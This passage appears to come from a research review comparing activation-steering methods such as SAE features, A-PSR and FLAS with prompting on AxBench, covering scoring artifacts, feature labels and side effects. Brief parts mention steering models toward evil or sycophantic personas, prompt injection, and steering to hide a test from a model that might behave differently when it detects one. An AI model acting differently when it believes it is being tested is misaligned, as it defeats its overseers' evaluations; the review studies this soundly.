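| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
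| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement they attribute to choosing better features appeared before they had filtered any. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun accounts for three-quarters of the gain (0.247 out of 0.330).

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they used different requests, or because LLM judges are unstable. Another likely reason is that they averaged each concept's ratings over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the result. In Heyman and Vandeputte's figures for one weak steering method, combining the ratings reply by reply gives 0.31, whereas averaging them first gives 0.68. Averaging over only five replies at a time should inflate the score less.

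The filter also removes some concepts from the average. Suppose four concepts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.4. If we drop the first two because their features have low output scores, the average rises to 0.7, though no concept is any easier to steer. Arad and colleagues compared their filtered average with prompting's average over all 500 concepts. Prompting's average might also have been higher on just the concepts the filter kept.

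Their main claim still looks right. In a separate test that counted words related to the concept, removing features with low output scores more than doubled the count, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also supports it, reporting only a weak rank correlation (0.298) between how interpretable a feature is and how well it steers. Across three models, choosing features by how much they change the model's next-token predictions improved steering by 52.52% over choosing them by output score. Such filters help an operator who can use any feature that works, but not one who needs a specific concept, such as the Forth Bridge, and whose only bridge feature fails the test.

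### New labels for the same kind of feature

Jørgensen and Hansen also blamed the labels. They replaced the labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They treated each SAE feature as a detector that flags a post when the feature is active on enough of the post's tokens, then matched features to the tags those features detected best. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

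With these labels, SAE steering of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored close to the LoRA score from AxBench, and about equal to it for several forums. It still scored below prompting, which had also improved. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is more convincing than the earlier rerun because they ran a control. They steered with 100 random features, keeping the original labels, and got scores largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. This suggests that the rest of their procedure doesn't inflate the scores much. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so most of the gain probably came from matching features to tags. The method didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for that model.

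Jørgensen and Hansen are wrong about one of the differences between their test and AxBench. They write that they chose a strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every method and concept, so individual strengths can't explain the higher scores. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose each strength on 15 requests at a time instead of five, which should have made the choice more reliable.

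| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic feature labels per layer | The same labels, minus features that failed the filter | Stack Exchange tags that matched a feature well |
| What decided the strength | Judge's combined score | Count of related words, divided by perplexity | Judge's combined score |
| Requests per concept | 5 to choose, 5 to test | 5 to choose, 5 to test | 20, in rotating groups of 15 and 5 |
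| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini (GPT-4o in one passage) |
| Ratings combined | For each reply | After averaging over replies | For each reply |
| Prompting tested on the same concepts | Yes | No | Yes |

Scores in different columns aren't comparable, even though all three studies use the same three ratings and a scale from 0 to 2. The claim that SAEs now match LoRA relies on such a comparison. The LoRA models were trained on the old concepts, and nobody retrained them on the new ones. LoRA might have improved with simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen's study makes a sound comparison between SAE steering and prompting, in which prompting scored higher.

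Later studies have changed the selection rule again. Yang and colleagues fix one strength per method for all concepts when they test other languages and smaller training sets. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trains two kinds of adapter on the AxBench concepts and chooses each concept's learning rate from the results on the other 499. These rules suit an operator who wants settings that work without tuning, but the original rule should usually produce higher scores and is a better match for an operator who will tune each vector.

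### The methods that beat prompting

By 2026 several steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte started from the fact that a prompt also changes the model's activations. They measured this change by running the same reply through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The change was large at some tokens, such as those at the ends of sentences, and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token.

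Their method therefore learns a direction v and a way of setting the strength for each token:

h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Here w and b are learned too. If w·h + b is negative, the token gets no push. A-PSR steers this way at every layer. Its strongest version learns to reproduce the activations that the prompt would have caused.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained one network, FLAS, to steer towards any concept. It takes a description of the concept and moves the activations in three small steps, recalculating the direction each time. An earlier network, HyperSteer, produces a single vector from the description. The table shows scores at layer 20, first for concepts the methods were trained on, then for new ones.

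| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| *Concepts used in training* | | |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| *New concepts* | | |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beat prompting in the smaller model, even on new concepts and with one fixed strength, where its 95% interval was 0.968 to 1.060. In the larger model, it led by only 0.022 on new concepts, which could easily be chance if the uncertainty is similar.

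These methods also take much more work than a prompt. FLAS adds 98 million trained parameters to the smaller model and 255 million to the larger one. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, and in the smaller model it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to beat prompting on new ones. Simpler methods add a fixed vector at a single layer, but none of those in Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison beat prompting in either model.

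The three separate ratings show where A-PSR's lead comes from.

| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 | 1.184 | 0.720 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 | 1.178 | 0.871 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 | 1.348 | 1.054 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 | 1.347 | 1.120 |

In Heyman and Vandeputte's breakdown, A-PSR produced more of the concept, while prompting kept the replies more relevant. The two methods are level in both models under the arithmetic mean. A-PSR wins under the harmonic mean because the lowest rating affects that mean most, and prompting's lowest rating was for the concept. Someone who cares more about relevance than about the concept could reasonably choose prompting. (The breakdown gives prompting slightly different overall scores from those in the previous table.)

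A reply can also score high on AxBench when few users would want it. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave the reply 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency. Its overall score was 1.5, far above the average of any method in these tables.

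Prompting also looks better when a comparison includes more side effects, as Yang and colleagues' does. They also tested the methods on the 2-billion-parameter model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In those languages, prompting kept all of its improvement in the AxBench score, A-PSR kept 92%, and FLAS kept only 43%.

### Other tasks, other winners

AxBench mostly tests whether a model can work a topic into its answer, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. Xenos and colleagues compared prompting with their own method, which steers along several directions at once. Prompting did better on AxBench, but their method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested.

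Heyman and Vandeputte got mixed results even with a single method. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and adjusted the strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. This is a fairer comparison than letting each method trade coherence for effect at its own rate. Average trait scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Prompting | A-PSR | Difference-in-means at one layer |
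|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

A-PSR's lead is small in the Llama models and substantial in Qwen. Difference-in-means wasn't close in any of them.

Prompting usually did better than A-PSR on the formatting rules. In the larger Gemma model, prompting achieved 85.7% compliance and the best version of A-PSR achieved 71.9%. Part of the reason is that some rules contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write. A vector for "several sections" can't specify that there should be three, as a prompt can. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the rules with such details, a version of A-PSR beat prompting in three of four models, but not in the larger Gemma.

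An operator can also use both. Adding a single-layer version of the method to the prompt raised compliance in all four models:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering | Change in coherence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

For someone who already has a prompt, this comparison is more useful than one between steering and prompting. A third condition, in which someone puts the same effort into improving the prompt, would make it more useful still.

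### Is prompting a fair rival?

Steering is worth comparing with prompting because prompting is easier to use. Anyone can type a prompt, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations, and most of the successful methods also need training examples. If a prompt works as well with fewer side effects, the operator has no reason to steer, even though prompting benefits from the developer's expensive work training the model to follow instructions.

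The main objection to using prompting as a yardstick for research is that training gives prompts an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen say the prompt baseline "can seem unfair" because developers trained the model to do exactly what the prompt asks. They didn't train it to respond to a vector taken from its activations. So if a vector steers the model less well than a prompt, that doesn't show that the vector fails to represent its concept, or that models don't represent concepts as directions.

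The comparison between steering and prompting is also less clear-cut now that some of the best steering methods learn from prompting. A-PSR copies the changes that a prompt makes inside the model. In the persona experiments, it trained only on replies where the prompt had worked and the text was coherent. When it beats prompting there, it is reproducing the prompt's successes more consistently. This may be very useful, but the method still depends on prompting.

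Steering may have practical advantages that AxBench doesn't test. Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt has no numerical setting for making a behaviour slightly stronger. Heyman and Vandeputte mention prompt injection, in which someone gives the model text that overrides its instructions, and behaviours that no known prompt produces reliably. These are good reasons to try steering. To claim that steering resists prompt injection better than prompting does, researchers would have to run the same attacks on a steered model and a prompted one.

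Steering can also be the better choice for removing a behaviour, as Macocco and colleagues found with toxic language. Sometimes a prompt would defeat its own purpose. For example, if a researcher wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, a prompt telling it to forget the test would reveal that there is one.

Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", so they expect it to be less useful in products, but they still value it as a way to check feature labels. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" fills the replies with baseball, and turning up other features doesn't, that is some evidence for the label, even if a prompt would have produced better writing about baseball.
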